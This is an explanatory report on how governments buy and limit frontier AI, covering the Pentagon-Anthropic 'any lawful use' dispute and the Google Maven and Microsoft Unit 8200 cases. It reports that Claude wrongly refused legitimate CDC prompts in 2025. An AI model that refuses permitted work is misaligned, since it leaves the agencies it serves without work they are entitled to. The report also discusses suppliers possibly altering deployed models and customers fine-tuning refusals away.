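# Will Governments Accept Outside Limits on How They Use Frontier AI?

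## Who can limit a government's use of AI

Frontier AI models are today's most capable general-purpose AI models. A few companies make them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and governments buy them for office work, intelligence analysis, cyber operations and selecting military targets. The US Department of Defense has allocated at least $75 billion to AI-driven programs since 2016, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York. Companies sell their models under usage policies, which are contract terms that list prohibited uses. A government's own limits come from constitutions, statutes, treaties and ministers' orders. The two sets of limits overlap a good deal, but not completely.

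Suppose that a defense ministry wants to use a model to search purchased location records and build profiles of the country's own residents. The law allows this, but the AI company's usage policy forbids it. The contract formally settles who decides, but in practice the answer also depends on where the model runs, because a company that cannot see how the ministry uses its model has little means of enforcing the contract. An outside limit is any restriction that the executive (the branch of government that carries out policy and commands the military) cannot lift alone, and the company is only one possible source of such limits.

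### How governments obtain the models

The simplest arrangement is a direct contract between a company and the government. In July 2025 the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has used the name Department of War since that September) signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of the paperwork, which the outlet obtained by suing. Besides delivering software, the companies agreed to brief officials on where the technology is going and run simulated scenarios with them, and they may receive briefings on military missions in return. A February 2026 amendment lets OpenAI place its engineers with combatant commands.

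It is harder to establish how much a direct supplier sees of the actual use. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of the OpenAI amendment. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says the company was unwilling to remove key technical safeguards for national security work. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) lists the safeguards OpenAI describes: the model runs only in the cloud, the company operates and updates classifiers (programs that check how customers use the model), and staff with security clearances take part. If that account is right, OpenAI can still see some of the use and change what the system will do. Whether the Pentagon may order OpenAI to remove a classifier that blocks a lawful task depends on terms that neither side has published.

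Governments often get a model as part of another company's product. The Maven Smart System, supplied by the software company Palantir, searches satellite, drone and social media data for people and objects of interest, and it incorporates Anthropic's model Claude. Smaller firms also act as intermediaries between model makers and the military. Fortune (2026) describes one, Ask Sage, whose platform is used by thousands of Pentagon teams and whose founder estimates the market at about $2 billion. In these arrangements, the model's maker may have a contract with the contractor but none with the ministry for that use.

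The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats it as undisputed that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" its model after delivering it. The company also cannot read the prompts. A monitoring tool in the government version of Claude gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the tool cannot intervene. The delivered model does not change until someone installs a newly trained one, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test first. Anthropic therefore has influence before delivery and again each time the customer wants a newer model.

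When a government uses a model through a cloud platform, a third company operates between the government and the model's maker. AWS's *Data protection*, the documentation for Amazon's Bedrock service, explains that Amazon copies the maker's software into accounts that the maker cannot enter, so the maker sees no logs, prompts or answers. Because Amazon runs the machines, it is in a far better position than the maker to cut off service. A maker that hosts its own model can cut off access itself within a day. *What happens when your AI gets turned off?* (Lee, 2026) recounts how Anthropic shut off access to two of its models on June 12, 2026, because a US export control directive required it to block use by foreign nationals.

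Makers have the least control over open-weight models, because they publish the weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, for others to download. Precision Federal, a contractor, says on its website that it carries weights into a classified network by one-way transfer and runs them offline, and that the training logs stay inside. It also offers further training, which a customer can use to try to remove refusals that the maker built in. The maker can't see how the model is used or switch it off. The license may still forbid certain uses, but the maker would probably learn of a breach only from a leak or a news report.

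Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, look at these arrangements from the buyer's side and treat the supplier's remaining influence as a threat. They list five forms of influence. A supplier can build its policy into the model, change the model's behavior with a new version, withdraw the service, or withhold the information that would explain a refusal. The fifth happens without anyone acting, as officers slowly come to expect only what the model will do. The paper makes a conceptual argument and does not measure these effects. The threat of withdrawal looks weak for a copy the supplier cannot reach, but the supplier can still decline to provide the next version. A replacement takes time because, as Scientific American reports, the hardest part is rewiring everything the customer has built around the old model.

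Wei and Shu's remedy is for the state to own the software that assigns tasks, keeps logs and approves actions, and to treat the models as replaceable parts. The Pentagon's purchasing has moved partly in this direction. PYMNTS's *Pentagon Links With 7 AI Giants After Anthropic Dispute* reports agreements with seven companies, which the Pentagon said would prevent "AI vendor lock". Trope, in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, adds that the Pentagon needs intellectual property rights from its contractors to modify AI systems without their help. Each such step reduces a supplier's bargaining power.

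### Five places a limit can come from

**The supplier.** A company can limit use through its usage policy, the model's training, and safeguards that run alongside the model. It can relax any of these limits whenever it chooses. Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work, for example, had fewer restrictions than its commercial policy and permitted offensive cyber operations. When a model is trained to refuse a task, the limit works without anyone having to notice a breach. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that restrictions inside Claude had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested. Such limits can also block work that the company is willing to support. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic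 then worked with the government to get the model running for the agency's mission.

A supplier can enforce a written usage policy only to the extent that it can see how the government uses its AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit", which the company had no technical means of enforcing. Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in a deadly airstrike on the first day of the Iran war, and he said he did not know, according to The Intercept.

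**The purchasing contract.** A usage policy binds a government only if it is part of a contract, and how an agency buys AI largely determines whose terms apply. Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law at George Washington University, describes the ways American agencies buy AI in a companion article, Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). An agency that buys AI as ordinary commercial software starts from the supplier's standard terms, including the usage policy. The same is usually true when AI is an add-on to an existing software license. Agencies that order from the catalog of the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing office, get the terms that office negotiated. A fully negotiated procurement gives an agency the most freedom to set terms but takes longer. The July 2025 agreements were "other transactions",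 a type of deal outside the main federal purchasing rules, in which the terms are whatever the two sides agree on.

An "any lawful use" clause overrides the supplier's usage policy and lets the government use the model for anything the law permits. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered such a clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The clause does not make an unlawful use lawful, but, as Tillipman stresses, it leaves the government as the first and often the only interpreter of the law at the moment of use. The ministry with the location records would therefore be able to proceed if it judged its use lawful, unless the supplier's own safeguards blocked it.

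A supplier cannot rewrite a signed contract alone. Tillipman points out that the US government, unlike an ordinary customer, can end a contract for its own convenience and, under many contracts, order changes within the general scope of the work. If the government breaks a term, a supplier under an ordinary federal contract typically has to keep working and seek relief afterwards, mostly in money, through a process that can take months or years. Agreements known as "other transactions" fall outside the statute that governs those disputes, so a supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. It may be able to terminate, but by then the use it objected to has already happened. Termination may not even be possible in wartime. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic tried to pull it from the military. The people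 whose records the ministry searched are not parties to the contract and usually cannot read it.

**The executive's own directives.** Ministries also write rules for themselves. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 governs autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Commanders and department lawyers are the most likely to notice a breach, and the chain of command handles the consequences. These rules can shape daily practice more than a statute that few officers have read. But the executive can amend or withdraw them on its own, so they are not outside limits. Directives can also be used to remove limits, which was the purpose of Hegseth's January order.

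**The legislature.** A statute applies no matter which company holds the contract, and the executive cannot repeal it. The US Congress usually sets defense policy through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which it passes each year. But legislators do not watch operations, so they may never hear of a violation unless someone has a duty to report it. Statutory review is meant to bring violations to light through checks on executive action that a law itself requires, such as court approval, reports to the legislature or an independent inspector. If these checks reveal a problem, legislators can hold officials to account, withhold money or tighten the law.

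American law places several checks on the Pentagon's power to designate a company a supply-chain risk. A designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it allows the Pentagon to exclude the company from contracts. Under one statute, the secretary must first put the reasons in writing and notify committees of Congress. Another gives the supplier a chance to respond, though the secretary may delay this in an emergency, and allows it 60 days to petition an appeals court. These checks apply only to excluding a supplier and do not limit how the Pentagon uses a model it keeps.

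**Courts and independent watchdogs.** Judges mostly enforce limits that a constitution or statute already contains, although their reading can make a limit much tighter or looser. A higher court can reverse their rulings, and the legislature can change the statute they rely on, but the executive can only appeal. A court can order a practice to stop, which no supplier can do, but someone has to bring the case, and people whose records a model has searched seldom find out. The supplier is a poor substitute plaintiff because, as Washington Technology notes, a company like OpenAI generally could not assert other people's constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. Inspectors with a right to see the files may find what no litigant would, but many can only report and recommend.

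Judges are cautious about national security. In an April 2026 order, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic while the litigation continued, partly because it did not want to manage military purchasing during an active conflict.

### Will, should and must

Much of the public argument mixes up whether governments will accept outside limits, whether they should, and whether the law requires them to. The legal question is the easiest to answer. Statutes and constitutional rights bind a ministry whether or not any contract mentions them, while a supplier's usage policy binds it only after it has agreed to the terms. What a government may do to a company that turns down its terms is a separate legal question. Two federal courts reached opposite results on it in 2026, under different statutes, after Anthropic refused an "any lawful use" clause. The California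 court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, and took it as undisputed that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI vendor it wants. As of November the appeals case was still open, with a request for rehearing on file, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

People who agree on every point of law, and on what the Pentagon will do next, can still disagree about whether a private company should limit a government's use of AI. One may believe that mass surveillance of residents needs a firm limit but that a company has no business setting it. Another may accept a company's limit as a stopgap because the legislature has not acted.

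The prediction is about how governments behave. A signed agreement is weak evidence of acceptance if the government can rewrite the terms later or if nobody can tell whether it has broken them. Stronger evidence would be a government keeping to a limit that put it at a disadvantage and letting an outsider check. A government can also stop accepting a limit. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance when the company's usage policy already barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions.

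## Earlier refusals by Google and Microsoft

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had precedents at two larger companies. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analyzing drone video. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled cloud and AI services used by an Israeli intelligence unit. Neither government blacklisted the company, and Google kept other business with the Pentagon, as Microsoft did with Israel's defense ministry. Both cases are also relevant to a general objection to supplier limits, that a government refused by one supplier will continue the same use with another.

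### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. The software was meant to identify vehicles and other objects in up to 38 categories, and it let the military track people as they moved between places. Google's role became public in March 2018, when the technology site Gizmodo published Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. Google told them it was providing tools from TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning software, to help detect objects in unclassified images. The system flagged images for a person to review, and Google said it was for "non-offensive uses only". The military had reportedly been using Maven against the Islamic State since December 2017. Flagging a truck is different from bombing it, but both can be steps in one operation, and some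 employees were angry that Google would help with drone surveillance at all.

Few people at Google had known about the contract. The company worked through a contractor, ECS Federal, on terms that restricted press releases, according to internal emails obtained by The Intercept (2018). Google told its staff that the project was worth only $9 million, but VentureBeat (2018) reported that the figure in the emails was $15 million over 18 months. Leaks also showed that executives hoped the project would grow to $250 million a year.

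More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter protesting the company's military AI contract with the Pentagon, and more than a dozen resigned. On June 1, 2018, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told a staff meeting that the company would not renew the contract, which ran until March 2019. Three people who were there said she blamed the harm the backlash had done to Google, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018). She is not on record as accusing the Pentagon of any misuse.

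A week after the meeting, Google published a set of AI principles. It promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help to do so. It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". It would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue. Peter Asaro, a media scholar who had co-written an academics' letter against Google's military work, called the weapons pledge "really strong". Stanford CIS's *Google just released a set of ethical principles* records his concern that the surveillance pledge left too much room, because standards differ around the world and Google had not said whose it meant. Even the weapons pledge might not have excluded Maven, given how Google had described the software. Google would have made that judgment itself, since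 the Pentagon was not a party to the principles and no outsider could enforce them.

In early 2019, Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, told employees that another technology company, which he did not name, would take over Google's work on Maven. In his email, obtained by The Intercept (2019), he wrote that the new company would run some Maven workloads on Google's ordinary cloud computing service, though not on its AI products. Google therefore continued to rent out computers for the program after withdrawing its AI work. It had also helped the Pentagon with the handover, and its internal ethics reviewers had approved the new vendor.

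The money is difficult to trace after that. Poulson reports in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* that ECS Federal held a $142 million Maven contract for drone and satellite surveillance, but that the government later deleted the public record of it, citing national security exceptions in the purchasing rules. The program survived, and the Maven Smart System carries its name today.

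On February 4, 2025, less than seven years after adopting its 2018 principles, Google replaced them with a version that left out the promises on weapons and surveillance. In Google's *Responsible AI*, senior executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis justified the change by writing that democracies should win the global competition for AI leadership, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that, among other things, protects people. These are reasons to work with democratic governments, but they don't explain why a company doing so should drop a promise against surveillance that breaks international norms.

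The employee pressure that had produced the pledges had also weakened by then. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a former employee who resigned over Maven said that layoffs had reduced workers' leverage and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists that staff had used to organize. Google went ahead with a new Pentagon agreement in 2026 despite a protest letter signed by about a thousand people.

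### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's electronic intelligence service, roughly equivalent to the US National Security Agency. On August 6, 2025, the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that the unit was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, one of the joint reports, is based on interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on leaked company documents.

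According to these sources, the unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of people it had classed as suspects. Its commander, Yossi Sariel, wanted to store the whole population's calls, and in late 2021 he met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to ask for the company's help. Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit on a separate, customized area of Azure. By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equal to about 200 million hours of audio, although the documents do not show how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said officers had used the recordings to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several others said the system had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks.

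Microsoft denied that its leadership had known of or supported the surveillance, and said Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting. The Israeli military first thanked Microsoft for its help with cybersecurity, then denied that the company had ever worked with it on storing or processing data. That denial is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found in its own accounts a few weeks later.

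In May 2025, after a first review in which it interviewed dozens of employees and read documents, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that Israel's defense ministry had broken its terms of service. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own machines, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. After the August reports, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry.

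Microsoft reached this decision without opening the unit's files, because its privacy commitments to customers prohibited it. The investigators relied on Microsoft's business records, including financial statements, internal documents and staff messages. From these they could tell how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services, but not whose voices were on the recordings. The journalists supplied that information, and Smith acknowledged that their sources knew things Microsoft could not find out. The records matched parts of the press account, and Microsoft considered that enough to act on.

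Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, says that Israeli representatives had an opportunity to provide information showing that the disabled services complied with the terms of service. It does not mention any reply. In public, Smith wrote of evidence that "supports elements" of the reporting and did not name Unit 8200. In private, the company told Israeli officials that the unit had violated the terms, according to sources in a Guardian report that the Irish Examiner republished as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*.

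This is a workable way to enforce a usage policy, but it depended on the data being in Microsoft's own data centers, which gave the company bills to examine, and on insiders talking to reporters. Without the leak, the May finding would probably have stood. Some people in the company may have had part of the missing information all along. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could easily have guessed what the audio files were. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, from May 2026, reports that headquarters later investigated whether the subsidiary had been open about the ministry's use, including use by other units, and that the subsidiary's head and several managers left.

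Within days of the August reports, and before the review had finished, Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings, as much as 8,000 terabytes, out of the Netherlands. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not comment, and no outsider has confirmed where the data went. Military officials said in The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data* that the unit had backed everything up before Microsoft acted and lost no data. A senior defense source told The Jerusalem Post that the cut-off was not harming operations. Officials would have reason to say this even if it were false, but the early transfer makes it believable that no data was lost.

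### How the two governments replaced their supplier

Google was easy to replace. It had competed with Amazon for a place on Maven, and the software it supplied was open source. Amazon and Microsoft also offered clouds built to hold secret data, which Google did not have at the time. After Greene's announcement, the Pentagon had nine months to find another supplier before the contract ended.

Microsoft should have been harder to replace, since Sariel had gone to the company because the military's own servers could not hold what he wanted to collect. But Israel had prepared for a supplier's refusal years before. Under a 2021 contract known as Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli government, including its security services and military units. The two companies may not suspend Israel's access even if it breaks their terms of service, according to a Guardian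 investigation excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Both companies deny evading any legal obligations. Microsoft had lost the bidding for Nimbus and never signed such a clause, so it kept the right to enforce its terms. When it did so, Israel already had contracts with two suppliers that had given up that right.

Google let a contract lapse, which any supplier may do without proving a breach. Microsoft stopped a use already under way by enforcing a term that its customer had accepted, so it needed evidence. For a government, such enforcement is the more serious interference because it can come without warning and while the supplier holds sensitive data. In *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, Berger (2025) welcomes companies as a check on surveillance where courts and internal watchdogs defer to the security services. He also expects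 security agencies to avoid private suppliers, especially foreign ones, if cut-offs become common. The Nimbus terms suggest that governments could instead keep the suppliers and remove their power to refuse.

Neither government publicly resisted much. The Pentagon cooperated in the handover and gave Google one of its four AI agreements of July 2025. Israel's response was commercial. Globes reported estimates that defense computing units had moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google by May 2026, leaving Microsoft mostly with simpler products such as desktop software. The ministry still meant to renew its Microsoft contract at the end of the year, on a smaller scale. Losing business is an ordinary result of refusing a customer, and much milder than exclusion by government order. But these mild responses are poor evidence that either government accepted the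 limit, because each accepted only the loss of one supplier for one task when others were available.

The objection therefore largely holds for the two uses themselves. Other contractors continued the drone-video analysis. The phone recordings survived, and Israeli officials say that the unit's work did too. There is less evidence on whether the work went on as well as before. No public record shows whether Maven lost time or accuracy when Google left. The Israeli military's own account is the only evidence on whether the unit also rebuilt its tools for searching and analyzing the recordings.

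The objection also assumes that another supplier will always step in. Members of Unit 8200 said it needed a large commercial cloud to go from storing suspects' calls to storing a whole population's. If Amazon and Google had been free to refuse and had done so, the unit would have had to buy its own servers or collect less. One source familiar with the project said buying servers would have been much cheaper than moving the data to Microsoft, so even a joint refusal might only have delayed the project. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has urged both companies to follow Microsoft's example, but the Nimbus terms prevent them from doing so.

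Google's refusal made it wary of defense work for some years, until it dropped the pledges. Microsoft is revising the checks it makes before signing national security contracts, and its employees can now report suspected misuse anonymously. These steps may affect future contracts, but not data that has already left Microsoft's servers.

The move may also have weakened another outside limit, the power of European courts. In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry warned that storing intelligence abroad exposed it to foreign law, since courts in Europe might order a cloud company to hand over data or restrict its services. Under Nimbus, Amazon and Google built data centers in Israel partly to avoid that risk. If the recordings ended up in those data centers, they are now beyond the reach of Dutch courts as well as Microsoft's terms of service.

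## The Pentagon's demand for any lawful use and Anthropic's refusal

When Google left Project Maven, it helped the Pentagon hand the work to another company. Anthropic repeatedly offered the same kind of help during its dispute with the Pentagon, which began in September 2025. The government instead ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and designated the company a supply-chain risk. The fullest account of how this happened is an August 27, 2026 order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which sets out the undisputed facts.

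### Working under the usage policy

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, models that Anthropic made for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. In June the Pentagon and the General Services Administration cleared Claude for the most sensitive unclassified work. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed its two-year agreement with Anthropic in July, and in August the General Services Administration arranged to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. Anthropic received its top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

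When the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, it did not object to the usage policy's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit. Amodei later told officials that he knew of no case in which the restrictions had obstructed a military operation. If he was right, the Pentagon had accepted limits that did not get in its way, so its acceptance is weak evidence of whether it would have kept to them under pressure.

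### What Anthropic could control

Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude by training it to follow human intentions, running safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and requiring customers to accept a usage policy. On Claude Gov, only the training directly affected what the model would do, because the monitoring tool could not intervene and the usage policy was just a contract term.

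Standard Claude models may refuse to work with classified documents, so Anthropic also trained its government models, Claude Gov, to handle them better. Before approving a new model, the Pentagon and cloud providers gave it prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its responses with a baseline and with human answers. Anthropic responded to their feedback but did not run or supervise the tests.

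The Pentagon still had some reason to care about the wording of a policy that Anthropic could not enforce. The companies whose platforms carried Claude had also agreed to the policy, and a cautious contractor might have declined a task because of it.

### The demand and the January memorandum

In September 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow the department, its contractors and their subcontractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

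On January 9, 2026, Hegseth extended the demand to every AI supplier. His six-page AI strategy for the Department of War (2026) called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into all of the department's contracts for AI services. He did not say who would decide whether a disputed use was lawful.

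The clause takes up a few lines in a document mostly about speed. Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of public release, and he created a board that would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute. He wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not behave quite as their developers intend. He also ordered a project to develop AI agents for work ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps by which a military finds and attacks a target. The 30-day goal also made the department more dependent on its suppliers' continued cooperation.

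### The emails

From December 4, 2025, to March 4, 2026, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei gave a different reason for each of the two restrictions. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill American troops or civilians. That objection would weaken as the models improved.

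His objection to mass surveillance was partly technical as well, since Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. But he also argued that AI had made possible forms of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated. An "any lawful use" clause could not settle this disagreement, because Anthropic's complaint was that the law allowed too much. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its principle of all lawful uses.

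In a January 15 email, Amodei wrote that his proposals came from knowing how these models fail, and that he was not second-guessing how the department conducted operations. Anthropic also argued that giving up the two limits would betray its founding purpose and values, so better results on reliability tests alone might not have changed its mind, at least on surveillance.

The argument had become public by then. Amodei published an essay in January calling for firm limits on AI abuses by democracies, and discussed the subject with the New York Times in February. News reports quoted Hegseth saying the Pentagon would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Amodei and Michael both mentioned the "noise" in their emails, which otherwise remained polite.

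### The deadline and the Defense Production Act

On February 24 Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, met Hegseth. According to Heck, whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors, which had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He did not suggest that Claude was unsafe or compromised.

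He ended by giving Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses." If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

That act, which dates from 1950, lets the president require companies to accept orders that the government considers necessary for national defense and to fill them ahead of other customers' orders. The president can also direct how companies allocate materials, services and facilities. It is less clear that the act can override a supplier's conditions on a product. The Commerce Department's regulations generally let a company reject a priority order when the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was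 one of those terms. The Pentagon also had little need to compel delivery of the models it already held, since only a contract kept it from the two forbidden uses. Compulsion would have mattered more for future models. But if the Pentagon had wanted Anthropic to train a refusal out of a model, it would have been demanding a new product, which is harder to require under a law about filling orders.

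On February 26, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the department makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He also called the two threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated the company as a security risk and the other treated its model as essential.

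A government can need a product from a company it distrusts. But the Pentagon later said it feared that Anthropic would tamper with a model before delivering it, and forcing a resentful company to train and deliver more models would have increased that danger. Hegseth did not carry out this threat.

### The orders of February 27 and the March designations

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. But agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. He threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during that period.

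A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defense. Yet he required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal when Hegseth posted, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026). The source said the deal would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of data on Americans, such as location, web browsing and financial records bought from data brokers. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Pentagon denied planning to use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Both accounts could be true,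 because officials who consider analyzing purchased records lawful may not think of it as mass surveillance. Anthropic was worried about this kind of gap in the law.

Civilian agencies acted quickly. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service the same day, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. The agency that maintains the US nuclear stockpile told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with questions and doubts about being associated with it.

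The formal paperwork came after Hegseth's post. Michael wrote a four-page memorandum on March 2 explaining why Anthropic was a risk. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3, and Anthropic received it the next day. Hegseth relied on two statutes, and two federal courts later disagreed about whether he had acted lawfully. The formal letter covered less than his post had. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that the letter affected only their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

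The two sides were still negotiating. On the morning of March 4, two days after describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach an agreement, and on March 5 Trump told Politico that he had "fired" Anthropic.

### The incidents behind the Pentagon's distrust

In his memorandum, Michael wrote that a potentially manageable business negotiation had turned into a national security threat. He cited the usage restrictions, Anthropic's statements to the press, and events that he thought showed the company trying to supervise military operations. He also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a mission. In the California case, the government's lawyers produced no evidence for that claim and argued instead that the company could secretly alter a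 future model before handing it over.

Michael wrote that Anthropic had asserted a role in approving operational decisions. He later traced this claim to a meeting on December 4, 2025. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its two limits. Anthropic denies ever asking for an approval role. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated the remark as an offer to allow exceptions, and found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. The offer made the restrictions more flexible, but it understandably alarmed the Pentagon, because an officer who needs a company's permission during a mission may see that as a veto, even if the company means it as a concession.

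In February 2026 the press reported that the military had used Claude during the US intervention in Venezuela. Michael told the court that an Anthropic executive had questioned one of the Pentagon's software vendors about the use of the company's technology in an operation. The court did not name the operation in its account of the facts, but it was probably the one in Venezuela. Michael regarded the remark as interference with a use that the existing contract clearly permitted, during active military operations.

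Anthropic says Amodei told the Pentagon before the president's order that the company had no objection to that use. The court record does not show what the executive's concern was. It could have been legal, ethical, or about whether Claude could do the job. Michael did not identify any step that Anthropic took to stop the use. A question to a contractor is weak evidence that a company is prepared to sabotage its own product, but it does suggest that Anthropic's interest in how the military used Claude went beyond drafting contract terms, and a customer could reasonably take note of that.

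The government's lawyers repeatedly brought up prompts that Claude had refused at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, presenting the refusals as one reason the Pentagon had lost trust in Anthropic. Amodei told Michael during their negotiations that the agency had been using the commercial model and that the problem was almost resolved. The court found nothing to suggest that the agency suspected malice or negligence, or was unhappy with the fix.

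This episode supports a general worry about AI suppliers more than a particular worry about Anthropic, since any developer can mistakenly train a model to refuse legitimate requests. An "any lawful use" clause would not have prevented the refusals, because they came from the model rather than the contract.

### Removing Claude

In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the whole department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems and networks. Contracting officers had to write the ban into current and future contracts, so defense contractors had to comply too. Hegseth also canceled the $200 million agreement. On March 26 the California court suspended the president's order and one of the designations, but it left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means.

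The 180 days ran out at the beginning of September with the work unfinished. On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he said the Maven Smart System and Palantir's other work had switched months earlier. The Pentagon had announced agreements with eight AI companies in May, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

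Michael said the change had "been great". According to him, military users of Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's model Grok faster than either. But he had not ordered the change as an experiment, and he had good reason to present it as a success. One official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent that 20 minutes of work there could take four hours on government systems. The official blamed features missing from GenAI.mil, where staff could not build AI agents or connect the system to their email, so this comparison is not a fair test of the replacement models either. Clearly, the Pentagon could replace Claude, and doing so took more than six months even with the secretary's backing.

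Michael called it a mistake for the Pentagon to have relied on a single model, since any developer might fall behind its competitors. That reason did not depend on who was right about the restrictions.

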